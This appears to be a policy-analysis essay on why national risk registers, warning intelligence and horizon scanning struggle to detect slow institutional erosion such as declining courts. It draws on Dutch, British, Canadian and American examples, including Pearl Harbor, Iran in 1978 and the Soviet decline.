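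The impact axis therefore captures slow erosion tolerably well. The likelihood axis is harder to apply, because experts must judge how likely the scenario is within five years, and for that an analyst must turn the decline into a storyline that could play out in that time. The easiest way to do this is to start with someone who has a plan. The ANV's 2022 themes encourage this approach, since the only one of the nine that names the democratic constitutional system is about foreign subversion. A domestic theme covers polarisation, extremism and terrorism, but there is no obvious place for an ordinary government that weakens its own courts. The 2026 scenario on the infiltration of public administration is closer to that case, but it too has an actor with a purpose and a turning point, the night of the local elections.

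Foreign operations show how small harms can add up on a risk grid. The ANV defines hybrid threats as a state's deliberate use of various instruments, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks, below the threshold of armed conflict. Each act may do little harm to national security, but together they undermine it.

Hostile acts can rate as more serious when they are assessed together, partly because their costs add up. If a hostile state causes twelve incidents that cost €45 million each, every one counts as limited, the lowest Dutch class. A single scenario containing all twelve costs €540 million and counts as serious, two classes higher. Repeated acts also leave less time to recover. If a city council needs a month to get over a smear campaign and a new one starts every month, the council spends the whole year recovering, even though each campaign is short. One act can also make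 another more effective, since a state can worsen tensions it did not create and then exploit them.

Analysts feel justified in adding these acts together because one government directs them. The decline of the courts also consists of many steps that hardly matter alone, but there may be no one directing it. The justice ministry leaves the vacancies open, the finance ministry holds down the budget, and whichever department lost the case complies late. These steps add up even without a hostile planner, but security analysts tend to look for one. When they find none, they assess each step separately and rate it as limited.

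The ANV introduced a discussion of latent threats in its 2022 edition to cover dangers that don't fit a five-year scenario. Analysts can use it to explain that the next five years may be the best time to prevent a danger even if it is very unlikely to do serious harm in that time, whereas a grid shows only the low likelihood.

The drawback is that latent threats have no position on the grid. They appear mainly in the nine thematic reports underlying the main one. The main report's summary offers three ways of reading the scored scenarios but mentions latent threats only once. A minister may realistically read only the summary, and would then see the wildfires and the hurricane but little about latent threats. So the Dutch also have an unranked list, kept in the same set of documents as the ranked one.

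### Two billion euros a year

Suppose assessors put a continuing harm on the Dutch grid anyway, such as slow and unreliable courts that cost the economy €2 billion a year because firms avoid contracts they can't enforce. The loss is already happening, so its likelihood is as high as the scale allows. Its impact depends on how many years the assessors count.

| Years counted | Total loss | Dutch impact class | Position on the 2022 grid |
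|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 billion | serious | same cell as wildfires and the flu epidemic |
| 5 | €10 billion | very serious | a cell with no scenarios in it |
| 30 | €60 billion | catastrophic | the top corner, also empty |

The courts' situation is the same in every row. Even on the lowest count, the loss would be among the dangers in the darkest occupied cells, and on the other two counts it would rank above everything the ANV scored.

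The empty cells in the corner of the grid meant for the worst dangers are less reassuring than they look, because the ANV's experts score events. If an event cost €10 billion and was more likely than not to occur in any five-year period, people would soon see it as a continuing problem, and another ministry would take it over. Continuing harms would fall in that corner if anyone scored them.

Continuing harms should not necessarily outrank the rest. Smoking kills well over 10,000 people a year in the Netherlands, which makes it very likely and catastrophic by the same arithmetic. Road accidents kill several hundred a year and would move from serious to very serious if assessors counted five years of deaths. A grid full of such harms would be useless to an emergency planner, and they are already well known. This is the best argument for the British split. The thirty-year total is also weak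 because it assumes nobody will do anything about the courts in all that time. British planners made a similar assumption in 2019 when they left countermeasures out of their worst-case pandemic.

Still, a fair comparison has to count both kinds of harm in the same way. A flood does most of its damage at once, but assessors also include the later costs of repair in its total. If they then count only the first year of a continuing loss, they have favoured the flood before they have judged either danger.

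### Democracy as an emergency

In July 2026, Britain restored some coverage of slow institutional erosion to its national risk matrix. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process. The register also gained an entry on significant disruption to the criminal justice system.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the entry on democracy covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of stolen information about a party or prominent person, and "deterioration of the online information space", along with any foreign involvement in these. Most of these happen on a particular day, but deterioration is a continuing process. It overlaps with the disinformation entry in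 the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and it now appears in a register that officials reserve for discrete events. Officials may have felt that an entry on threats to democracy would look odd without it.

The assessment window may also be too short. If officials judge interference over two years, as they do other malicious risks, the window could close before the most important vote, the next general election, which as of July 2026 wasn't due until 2029.

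Another new entry illustrates how an event that harms an institution is scored. In it, a cyberattack on police systems compromises investigations and prosecutions, endangers staff and cuts officers off from intelligence. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact at moderate, the same scores they give to a cyberattack on a water company. The worst effects last several days, and the disruption could last for months. British impact scores include effects on the police and the courts, but this score covers a temporary disruption to a police force that was working normally beforehand. That assumption may not hold if the force has been in slow decline.

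The criminal justice entry has the same limitation. The UK Government's guide attributes the new entries on essential services to operational and system-wide pressures, then says they reflect the potential for sudden strain. Such pressures can build for years, and the sudden strain is the point at which they become impossible to ignore. The worst case for public disorder in police-resilience evidence published by the UK Parliament is similar. Unrest breaks out in several places at once, lasts for days and stretches police and courts. How far it stretches them depends on how many officers, judges and prison places the country had beforehand. A scenario takes that capacity as given, although a decade of budget decisions may have affected the outcome more than the riot did.

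Public trust in politics is a good test of what national risk assessments miss, because researchers have measured it for a long time. The House of Lords Library (2026) collects the main British figures, including a King's College London finding that confidence in Parliament has halved since 1990. At a steady rate, that would be a fall of about 10% every five years, or about 4% every two. A 4% fall is too small to be written up as a worst-case scenario, but sixteen in a row would halve confidence without an emergency at any point.

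The other figures are mixed. In 2025, the National Centre for Social Research reported that 12% of the public trusted governments to put the country before their party most of the time, the lowest it had recorded. But the Electoral Commission's survey of December 2024 found that satisfaction with the running of elections was close to its all-time high, and that trust in politicians had risen from 10% to 14%. Trust is also an imperfect measure of erosion, because it may fall when a parliament works worse or when voters learn more about how it always worked.

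In March 2026 Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, reported to the government on foreign financial interference in British politics. He found no immediate crisis of democratic legitimacy but a worrying long-term loss of trust, and warned that a loss of confidence could lead to a rapid downward spiral. A grid that scores risks over two years would give a crisis a low likelihood and would have no place for the long-term loss. A Dutch analyst would probably recognise the situation he describes as a latent threat.

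Listing erosion as an event gives the danger an owner, a place in planning exercises and some publicity, but not a suitable remedy. A week before the new register came out, ministers announced tougher checks on company donations to political parties and a cap on donations from overseas. These measures change the rules of politics and work over several elections, and no emergency planner could have made them. An event entry is also easier to add than to remove. The 2026 edition dropped the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain now relies on them less, but it is hard to say what would have to happen for officials to drop the entry on democracy.

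## Can warning intelligence detect a gradual change?

Warning analysts follow a danger while it is still building up, whereas risk assessors need a scenario with a beginning and an end before they can score it. Warning analysts can detect slow preparations for an attack, sometimes months ahead. They find it much harder to detect a decline in a country's institutions that lasts for many years and has no attacker behind it, partly because of how they decide when to raise an alarm.

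### Watching for an attack

The classic account of the method is Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which draws on her about 25 years as a warning analyst for the US government. She wrote the original in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, so most of its examples come from the Second World War and the Cold War.

Analysts begin with competing hypotheses about an adversary, for example that it will attack its neighbour in force, make a limited attack or not attack at all. They work out what the adversary would have to do before each kind of attack. An army that is about to invade needs ammunition and fuel near the border, and it has to move its troops or put them on alert. Analysts list these steps as indicators and refine the list using what they know of the adversary's doctrine and its conduct in earlier crises. Grabo distinguishes an indicator, which is a step that analysts expect,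 from an indication, which is evidence that the step is happening. For example, if a call-up of reservists is an indicator, a report that reservists in one border town received their papers on Tuesday is an indication.

The list has limited use because, even before a major war, an adversary takes only some of the listed steps, and the agencies see only some of those. Grabo wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". She put more faith in a chronology, in which the analyst enters every odd report under the date the event happened. A chronology can reveal connections that are easy to miss in daily reporting. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May. By July their presence was no longer new, and someone who read only the latest reports could have concluded that the danger was passing.

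Strategic warning is a judgement that hostile action is likely at some point, and analysts may reach it weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning comes when forces are already moving towards their target, and is mostly a matter for commanders with radar. When a court system declines, no single event corresponds to the launch of an attack, so only strategic warning could help.

An analyst with some evidence of a threat has to choose between raising the alarm and waiting for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice and revisits Pearl Harbor. In the model, the analyst updates the probabilities of the possible scenarios as signals come in and considers how fast the crisis is moving. Waiting makes a warning firmer but leaves less time to act on it. When an attack is approaching, the analyst eventually runs out of time and has to decide. But if an institution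 is losing 3% of its capacity a year, waiting another year means losing only another 3% and gaining another year of data, so waiting looks sensible every year.

### Signals, noise and stubborn errors

Pearl Harbor is the standard example of how evidence gets lost. Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, distinguished the signals that pointed to the Japanese attack from the noise, the much larger body of material that pointed elsewhere. The signals were scattered across several government agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of them, and secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that other reports suggested attacks on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier alerts that came to nothing had lowered America's guard. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that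 officials fixed on familiar dangers and neglected likely ones.

When change is gradual, it is hard to tell which pieces of information are signals. An intercepted message about the ships in Pearl Harbor looks like a clear warning to anyone who knows about the attack that followed, but an unfilled judicial post doesn't, because healthy court systems have unfilled posts too. The vacancy can indicate erosion only when combined with other evidence from other years.

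Betts, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that many sources of intelligence failure are dilemmas that no reform can cure. He thought major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies create new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, for instance, leaders learn to discount what they say. Grabo was more hopeful about this. She saw the warning analyst as the intelligence community's devil's advocate, but she thought experienced analysts often calmed a panic because they knew the facts well enough to recognise a baseless rumour.

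### What an alarm is worth

Part of this problem is arithmetic. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a statistical model that ranks countries by their risk of a crisis two years later. A crisis here means a civil war, a mass killing by the state, the collapse of central authority or an abrupt turn away from democracy. The team tested the model on data from 1995 to 2004, which gave 1,246 cases, each covering one country in one year. Only 21 cases, or 1.7%, led to a crisis. The team counted a place in the riskiest fifth of the ranking as a prediction of crisis.

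The alarm came before 18 of the 21 crises (86%) and in 233 of the 1,225 cases where no crisis followed (19%), so it was about 4.5 times as likely before a crisis. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, an analyst multiplies the starting odds of a crisis by that ratio, which raises them from about 1:58 to about 1:13, a probability of 7%. Although the model is good, about 13 of every 14 alarms were false because calm cases far outnumbered crises.

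The team also reported how the 21 crises were spread across the ranking, so readers can estimate how a stricter or looser alarm would have performed.

| Alarm covers the riskiest | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Chance of a crisis after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tenth | 14 | 7 | about 111 | 11% |
| fifth | 18 | 3 | 233 | 7% |
| two fifths | 19 | 2 | about 479 | 4% |
| three fifths | 21 | 0 | about 727 | 3% |

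The strictest alarm setting halves the number of false alarms but misses four more crises. The setting that misses no crises sets off alarms for most of the world. A better model would improve the results at every setting, but someone would still have to choose which one to use.

Which row is right depends on what officials do when the alarm goes off. In the second row, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the net benefit of a timely response is more than about 13 times the cost of a needless one. Asking two analysts to look harder at a country easily meets that test, but suspending its aid may not. People seem to be poor at weighing false alarms against missed dangers. In an experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found that when a danger was unlikely, participants did not fully account for the cost of false alarms in the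 price they would pay for warnings. Their behaviour best fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and missed dangers as the same kind of error.

### The decline that never sets off the alarm

Suppose officials track how many cases the courts finish each year and set an alarm for a 10% fall from the previous year. If the number falls by 3% every year, the alarm never sounds, because each year's lower figure becomes the baseline for the next. After ten years, the courts finish about 26% fewer cases than they did at the start (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74).

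Officials can solve this by using a fixed baseline, comparing every year with the first one. The same 10% alarm then goes off in the fourth year, when the total loss reaches 11%. But this also causes more false alarms. Suppose a court system isn't in decline, but its output rises or falls at random each year from the previous year's level, with a standard deviation of 4%. The year-on-year alarm has about a 6% chance of going off at some point in ten years, while the fixed-baseline alarm has about a one in three chance. An office that tracked thirty such indicators would get about two false alarms in a decade with year-on-year comparisons and about ten with a fixed baseline.

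Ten false alarms in ten years are tolerable if each one takes an official a few days to check, but they would do serious damage if each one set off a public row about the state of the courts. It also matters who picks the starting year for comparison, because a government can choose one in which the courts were already doing badly, and its opponents can choose the best year on record. Officials who pick indicators for AI will also have to decide what an alarm should set off and who picks the starting year.

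In practice, warning analysis tends to use the moving baseline. According to Grabo, analysts dropped some very long-term preparations from their lists because a programme to build submarines over many years is little evidence of whether war is coming. That was reasonable for predicting attacks, but it leaves the slowest changes unwatched. She also observed that an analyst who knows almost nothing can judge every day that things are normal and be right about 95% of the time, because things usually are normal. During a slow decline, that judgement can be right every day if "normal" means much the same as last month.

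Bayes' theorem also shows how analysts can miss a decline by ignoring weak evidence. Suppose that an unfilled post or a ministry's late compliance with a judgment is 1.2 times as likely in a declining court system as in a healthy one. Each item is such weak evidence that a busy analyst will ignore it. But twelve such items, if they are independent, multiply the odds of decline by almost nine and raise a 2% suspicion to 15%. An analyst who ignores each one is still at 2%. The true figure would be lower than 15% because the items are unlikely to be fully independent, since one tight budget could explain several of them. Grabo's chronology is a natural remedy, although somebody would have to maintain it for ten years, and she was thinking of months.

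### Iran in 1978

A well-known controversy in American intelligence concerns Iran, a state that was weakening from within. Unrest built up there over months. Police killed demonstrators in the city of Qom in January 1978, mourners gathered forty days later as Shia custom requires, troops killed some of the mourners in Tabriz, and the cycle began again. In August the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. At the end of September the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to remain in power for the next ten years. He left the country on 16 January 1979. With hindsight, Goldstone and colleagues date the start of the crisis to October 1977.

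A declassified postmortem written for the CIA traced much of the error to analysts' belief that the Shah would use overwhelming force if his throne were in danger. Because he held back, they inferred that it was not. Each month of restraint therefore reassured them, and almost nothing short of his fall could have proved them wrong.

The analysts deserve some sympathy because the Shah had survived serious unrest before, was secretly being treated for cancer, and hesitated more than most people who knew him would have predicted. Nobody would have listed his hesitation as an indicator. But a drifting baseline does little to excuse their failure, because hundreds of thousands of people marched in Tehran in early September, which was abnormal by any standard. The analysts had the evidence and misread it. Grabo, writing before these events, quoted a colleague who explained every warning failure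 the same way: "People just will not believe their indications."

### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The Soviet case is closer to institutional erosion, because the decline lasted for decades. By the CIA's own estimates, Soviet economic growth fell from about 5% a year in the late 1960s to about 3% in the early 1970s, then to about 2% for the next ten years. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, critics led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the agency of missing the collapse and of greatly overstating the size of the Soviet economy, which it had put at about half of America's in the 1980s.

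Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis for much of that decade, answered that his analysts had reported the decline all along. The record largely supports him. Agency economists described the slowdown from the 1970s onwards, including in public. In April 1991, four months before hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, CIA analysts warned that the Soviet system was in crisis and that preparations to use force were under way.

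*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures. It rates separately how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the warning travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the leaders were. On the first measure, the CIA did well on the Soviet slowdown and rather worse on where it could lead. A report that growth has slowed to 2% does not tell a president that the Soviet state may cease to exist.

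Analysts in 1985 probably could not have justified the second statement. Many states stagnate for decades without falling apart, and the Soviet Union fell apart after a new leader made unusual choices. A forecast of collapse within six years would have been a lucky guess. But analysts could have asked a more modest question, of the sort that horizon scanners ask, about what would follow if the Soviet economy went on like this for another ten years.

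The growth figures also show how a slow decline can come to look like stability. Growth deteriorated most in the early 1970s, when few people thought the Soviet Union was in danger. By the early 1980s growth was about as weak as in the previous five years, so comparing the two periods would have given no cause for alarm.

### Forecasting crises from slow conditions

The most successful attempt to base warnings on slowly changing conditions is the Political Instability Task Force, the project behind the forecasts of Goldstone and colleagues. The US government set it up in the mid-1990s, with CIA funding. Its researchers look at what kind of country is likely to have a crisis, rather than following troop movements or intercepted messages.

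They started with 141 crises between 1955 and 2003 in countries of more than half a million people, and had usable data for 117 of them. They borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare patients with similar healthy people. For each crisis, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that were stable at the time and compared all four countries as they had been two years before the crisis.

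The final model kept four of the many variables tested: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Ethnic diversity, inequality, inflation and oil exports did not improve the model once it included these four. Regime type mattered most. The odds of a crisis were highest in partial democracies with factionalism, where elections have some effect but rival blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. Their odds were more than 30 times those of full autocracies.

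The model correctly classified about 80% of cases two years ahead and 75% four years ahead. The team estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth of the ranking had a crisis within five years. This is much earlier warning than Grabo's analysts could offer.

The 80% figure is easy to misread, because a forecast of no crisis anywhere between 1995 and 2004 would have been right 98% of the time but useless. The model's value is in ranking the countries heading for a crisis near the top. Slides from Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, also report an accuracy of roughly 80% for the Task Force's forecasts, but there the figure is the chance that a model ranks a country heading for a crisis above one that isn't. They compare this with the performance of superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. According to the slides, the government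 has actively used the models since about 2005.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected to how the model measures factionalism. The coders whose data it uses count some low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as a sign of factionalism, so the model may partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of violence and protest, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. That is good evidence against the claim that factionalism merely stands in for unrest, but coders who know a country's later history may still see factions more readily.

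The test on 1995 to 2004 was also not entirely blind. The team estimated the model's weights using only earlier years, as an analyst at the time would have had to, but it had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. However, the team later added four crises that had played no part in building the model, and three of them were in the riskiest fifth.

Simple models have remained competitive since then. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) describes two minimal models built from Task Force data, for one and two years ahead, whose predictions a reader can fully explain. It is still unclear what an official should do when a model and an expert disagree. Goldstone has written separately that decision-makers often have no sound way of choosing between them.

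The Task Force is only a partial counterexample for institutional erosion. It shows that slow-changing conditions help predict the future, but it forecasts sudden events. A turn away from democracy normally counts as a crisis only if a country falls by six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. A country that lost one point a year for ten years would never fall by more than three points in three years. If nothing else went wrong, it would count as stable, because the definition of a crisis also measures change against a drifting baseline.

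It is also not clear that the model would have helped with the two controversies. Its builders class absolute monarchies and repressive one-party states as full autocracies, which are among the most stable regimes in their data. That class would probably have included the Soviet Union for most of the 1980s and Iran under the Shah.

### When the warning arrives and nothing happens

Detecting and reporting a slow decline would not be enough by Grabo's standard. She held that a warning fails if nobody acts on it, however good the analysis, and her example was the Korean War. American intelligence first detected Chinese troops in Korea in late October 1950, and on 15 November an interagency committee gave what she considered substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Nobody halted the UN advance towards the Chinese border, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. A National Intelligence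 University monograph on the theory of warning (2024) similarly treats warning and response as a single process.

Betts largely blamed the leaders, but Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, study when a warning about a foreign war persuades a government to act. Meyer and Otto (2016) had argued in *How to warn* that researchers tend to confuse signs of trouble with warnings. By that distinction, a table of Soviet growth rates was a sign of trouble but not a warning, because it did not spell out what might follow.

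In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) sums up a research team's study of cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. He says that the literature overestimates how many real warnings leaders receive and underestimates how hard it is to persuade them. Many warnings were vague or hedged. Leaders also hear warnings constantly, usually from people who want money, and they learn to look for the motive behind each one. Meyer accepts that the main reason warnings fail may still be that leaders cannot bear unwelcome advice. But he thinks experts could do much better by stating how likely the harm is, when it would come and what a leader could do about it today.

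Anyone warning of institutional erosion will struggle to follow this advice, because they can't give a date and the worst consequences may fall under a later government. Meyer found that the most effective warners tend to have personal contacts with decision-makers and to share their political outlook. If the government itself is weakening the courts, the people it trusts most may be the least inclined to see a problem, and it can dismiss everyone else as partisan. Effective warners are also willing to take professional risks. In 2020 the US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command of an aircraft carrier after his outspoken warning about Covid-19 on board went to too many people. A civil servant worried about a slow trend has less evidence than Crozier had, and may reasonably decide that speaking up isn't worth risking a career.

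Organisations that try to prevent wars have the same trouble. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, reports that early warning systems are getting better at spotting protest and violence but often miss underlying causes, including falling trust in state institutions. Governments and donors tend to activate these systems only when a crisis is close. The paper recommends setting clear thresholds for action and having agencies agree beforehand how they will respond. This would help with slow decline, because officials would no longer have to decide each year whether another 3% decline is worth contesting.

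Officials may still resist agreeing to such thresholds. Grabo thought they were most open to early, uncertain warnings when they could take a small first step, and least open when the danger looked remote and acting on it meant reversing a policy they had just adopted. There is therefore a fair chance that a justice minister will act on a warning if she has to fill six vacant judgeships by the autumn, but probably very little chance if she has to abandon her new system for appointing judges, even if that system is doing more of the damage.

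## What does horizon scanning add, and does it change priorities?

Horizon scanners look for early evidence of any kind of change, whereas warning analysts watch for signs of a danger they already have in mind. Scanners work out where a change might lead over ten or twenty years and brief policymakers long before there is an attack or a collapse to warn about. This approach suits slow harms better than a risk grid does, and scanners often rank slow harms near the top of their lists. There is much less evidence that governments spend money differently as a result.

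### From a newspaper cutting to a briefing

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) that officials can use with little or no experience, explains how to do horizon scanning. A team first agrees on a question and a period to study. The question should be fairly broad, since a team that studies the future of the car may miss changes in how people travel without one. The team then recruits up to ten scanners from different backgrounds to search sources they wouldn't normally read, such as foreign newspapers and specialist journals. They look for weak signals, which are early and often ambiguous signs of change, such as one court trying out software that drafts judgments.

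Each scanner writes a page a week about one development and why it might matter. On the sample form in GO-Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024), the scanner also rates the development's potential impact and the certainty of its outcome from 1 to 5, and estimates when it would take effect. Ten scanners produce about 60 pages in six weeks. At a workshop, the team then places the developments on a four-cell matrix of likelihood and impact and picks perhaps four to eight for its report.

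So the team uses the matrix again when it discards most of its material. GO-Science advises teams to keep some unlikely changes with a high impact, but a likely change with a low impact goes in a cell for events that somebody should manage. An unfilled judicial post would end up there if the team assessed it alone. If the scanners have already grouped their pages by theme, ten pages about vacancies, budgets and ignored judgments together describe a decline that could reach the top corner of the matrix.

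In a second workshop, participants sort the forces behind the changes by importance and by how certain their outcome is. GO-Science advises acting now on those that are both important and certain, so a court system that is certain to keep weakening would get immediate attention.

The team builds scenarios from forces that are important but uncertain. It chooses two that are independent of each other and treats each as a line between two extremes. Crossing the lines gives four possible futures, usually ten to twenty years away. Officials can then test a policy against all four and change the parts that work in only one. A project on British society in 2050 used economic growth with technical progress as one line and social cohesion with trust in institutions as the other, although trust in institutions has no entry of its own among Britain's chronic risks.

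### Three risks at a time

The group exercise that the UK Government published with its *Chronic Risks Analysis* is a short version of this procedure. Officials recommend working on the most challenging scenario, but the group has to fill in the rings of consequences itself.

In the AI-designed ransomware example, a group might conclude that in the first ring, two to three years out, firms without enough skilled defenders would hand their security to a few large providers. Three to five years out, a fault at one provider would then stop thousands of firms at once, and young people would have fewer jobs in which to learn security work. Five to twenty years out, the country could have hardly anyone left who can run these systems without the providers. The group would have arrived at another of the government's chronic risks, the dominance of global technology companies, without any single attack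 having been decisive.

The group then looks for things to change now, ways to cope, opportunities to exploit, activities to continue and activities to stop. Asking what to stop is useful when the harm comes from an organisation's own habits.

The third ring is a poor forecast, however vivid it is. If each ring has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a one-in-eight chance of happening. There are also 2,300 ways to choose three of the 25 assessed risks, so a group that repeats the exercise five times tries about 0.2% of them.

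### Only what is new

The Dutch ANV scans the horizon between its risk assessments. Its *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2024) updates the 2022 assessment without rescoring any scenario. Teams from its member organisations searched the literature by type of threat and again by broad field, such as technology or the economy, then met to discuss which developments in one area could affect another. They found that seven of the nine threat themes had at least partly worsened in about two years.

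The in-depth volume includes a technology watch covering seven fields, the first of which is AI. The ANV expects generative AI to make disinformation more plentiful and harder to recognise, and to help less skilled hackers. It also describes a slower harm. People can't always predict what AI systems will do, and over time this could reduce trust in the government bodies that use them.

The teams looked only for what was new since early 2022 and left out threats that had not changed substantially. The scan could therefore miss a court system that was already losing 3% of its capacity a year in 2022, for the same reason that a year-on-year alarm does. It included climate change because climate change is accelerating.

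The ANV's scans from 2018 to 2020 had no explicit link to a strategy. For the 2024 edition, the clients sat on a steering committee, and the government planned to use the findings to update how it carries out its Security Strategy. This closer link shortened the scan's horizon. The analysts mostly looked ahead to 2029, when the strategy ends, which is about as far as the risk assessment's five-year window reaches. They told the strategists to expect painful choices and to accept that some things cannot be done, but did not suggest which.

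The ANV's 2026 assessment also found that the risks had grown, but this agreement is weak evidence for the scan's findings because the same network wrote both.

### Canada's ranking

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, ranked slow dangers against sudden ones in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), which compares 35 possible disruptions drawn from literature, interviews and workshops. According to a government answer on openparliament.ca, the unit sent a survey to about 2,000 people in its expert network, and 491 replied, 258 of them from the federal government. They rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated how soon it could occur, from one year to "ten or more".

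| Combined rank | Disruption | Expected around | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true | 2027 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 2031 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Overwhelmed emergency response | 2030 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 2028 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 2029 | 5 | below 10 |
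| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 2030 | 10 | below 10 |
| 7 | Scarce natural resources | 2032 | below 10 | 10 |
| 8 | Downward social mobility | 2029 | 6 | below 10 |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 2030 | below 10 | 3 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 2030 | below 10 | 9 |

Most of these are lasting conditions, which a register of emergencies would leave out. The entry on democracy describes elected officials passing laws that dismantle democratic institutions, a plain case of institutional erosion. It ranked above world war, which came first for impact but missed the combined top ten. The wording of the question helps explain why slow dangers ranked so high. Respondents had to imagine that "a circumstance reaches a critical point and becomes the new normal", or that a significant event happens. A gradual decline fits that description, and respondents did not have to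 place it within two or five years.

The AI entry is harder to interpret. Its title suggests loss of control, but its description says AI develops quickly and spreads widely, society can't keep up, and few people understand where and how others are using it. Respondents who reacted to the title were rating a different danger from those who reacted to the description. By late 2026 the description had arguably come true, about four years early, but the loss of control suggested by the title had not. AI also contributes to the top entry, in which a flood of human and AI-generated content makes it almost impossible to know what is real.

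The Canadian scores are rough. British and Dutch likelihood classes have percentages attached, but the Canadian ones don't, so two people could both choose 4 and mean different probabilities. The unit chose people for their expertise in one or more of the subjects and then asked each of them to rate all 35, so a specialist in antibiotics also rated the chance of civil war in the United States. Averaging also pulled the dates toward the middle of the range. If half the respondents expected a disruption next year and the other half chose ten years or more, the average would be five and a half. An average of ten would require everyone to choose the last option. It therefore means little that no disruption's average date fell in the first two years or beyond the ninth.

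Policy Horizons Canada also asked which disruptions would make others more likely. Six of the top ten, including the AI entry, were closely linked, and the unit concluded that they were even more probable than their scores implied. But respondents had to name two links for each of seven disruptions, so the survey was bound to find links. Some respondents may also have considered these links when they first rated likelihood, in which case the unit counted them twice.

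The unit finally picked out eight disruptions it thought the survey had underrated, including world war and the failure of antibiotics. It argued that people sometimes think a terrible event is improbable because it is too hard to imagine. Singling out these disruptions is a sensible precaution, but the selection rests on the staff's own judgement, and they listed the eight alphabetically rather than by priority.

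### The end of Global Trends

The best-known long-range scan was Global Trends, which the US National Intelligence Council, the intelligence community's centre for long-term analysis, began in 1997. The council published a new edition every four or five years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Editions usually came out early in a presidential term, when a new administration was still choosing its priorities.

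In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the *Global Trends* reports, and rejected its draft of the 2025 edition. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, her office accused the group of pushing partisan politics and said the draft broke professional standards of analysis and conflicted with all the president's national security priorities. Former officials gave a different explanation in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, saying that the climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda.

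Outsiders can't judge the complaint about standards without seeing the draft. The complaint about priorities is odd whatever the draft contained, because a long-range scan is worth funding only if its findings may conflict with current priorities. Gabbard also told the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. The main public assessment that remains, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), covers threats "primarily during the next year". A future administration could revive the series, but it would have to recruit a new team and repeat months of work.

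Horizon-scanning offices in other countries also depend on their governments. Singapore started a national scanning programme in 2004, after the SARS outbreak, and later added a Centre for Strategic Futures, which now sits in the Prime Minister's Office. Policy Horizons Canada reports through a deputy minister to the minister responsible for employment. An office close to the prime minister should find it easier to be heard, but closeness didn't protect the American group.

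### Does anyone spend money differently?

Global Trends has a good record of naming dangers. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with foreseeing global pandemics and increased migration. The 2008 edition named the SARS coronavirus as a possible source of a pandemic, but American hospitals still ran short of masks in 2020. Pillar also counts only successes. A series that describes dozens of possibilities will get some of them right, so a fair check would need to include the ones that never happened.

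Scenarios are difficult to check in that way. GO-Science tells its readers that no single scenario will come true but that parts of several probably will, and almost any future is consistent with this. Critics can reasonably call such work unfalsifiable. Scanners reply that they are trying to help officials notice change earlier and write policies that would work in more than one future, not to make predictions.

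This is a fair answer, but if the aim is preparation, the test is whether officials are better prepared for the dangers that scanners described than for similar dangers they missed. GO-Science concedes that effects such as avoiding a bad idea are hard to trace to the scanning. A scanning team could make this easier by recording, at the time of the briefing, how much a department plans to spend on a danger, then checking again two years later.

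The published evidence is thinner than that. GO-Science's *Futures tools and methods case studies* (2024) describe the impact of each project, but GO-Science collected them to illustrate its tools, so failures are unlikely to appear. One of them, *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), describes the environment department's effort to build a scanning capability. The results included a report on megatrends, which the department could have produced without changing any decisions.

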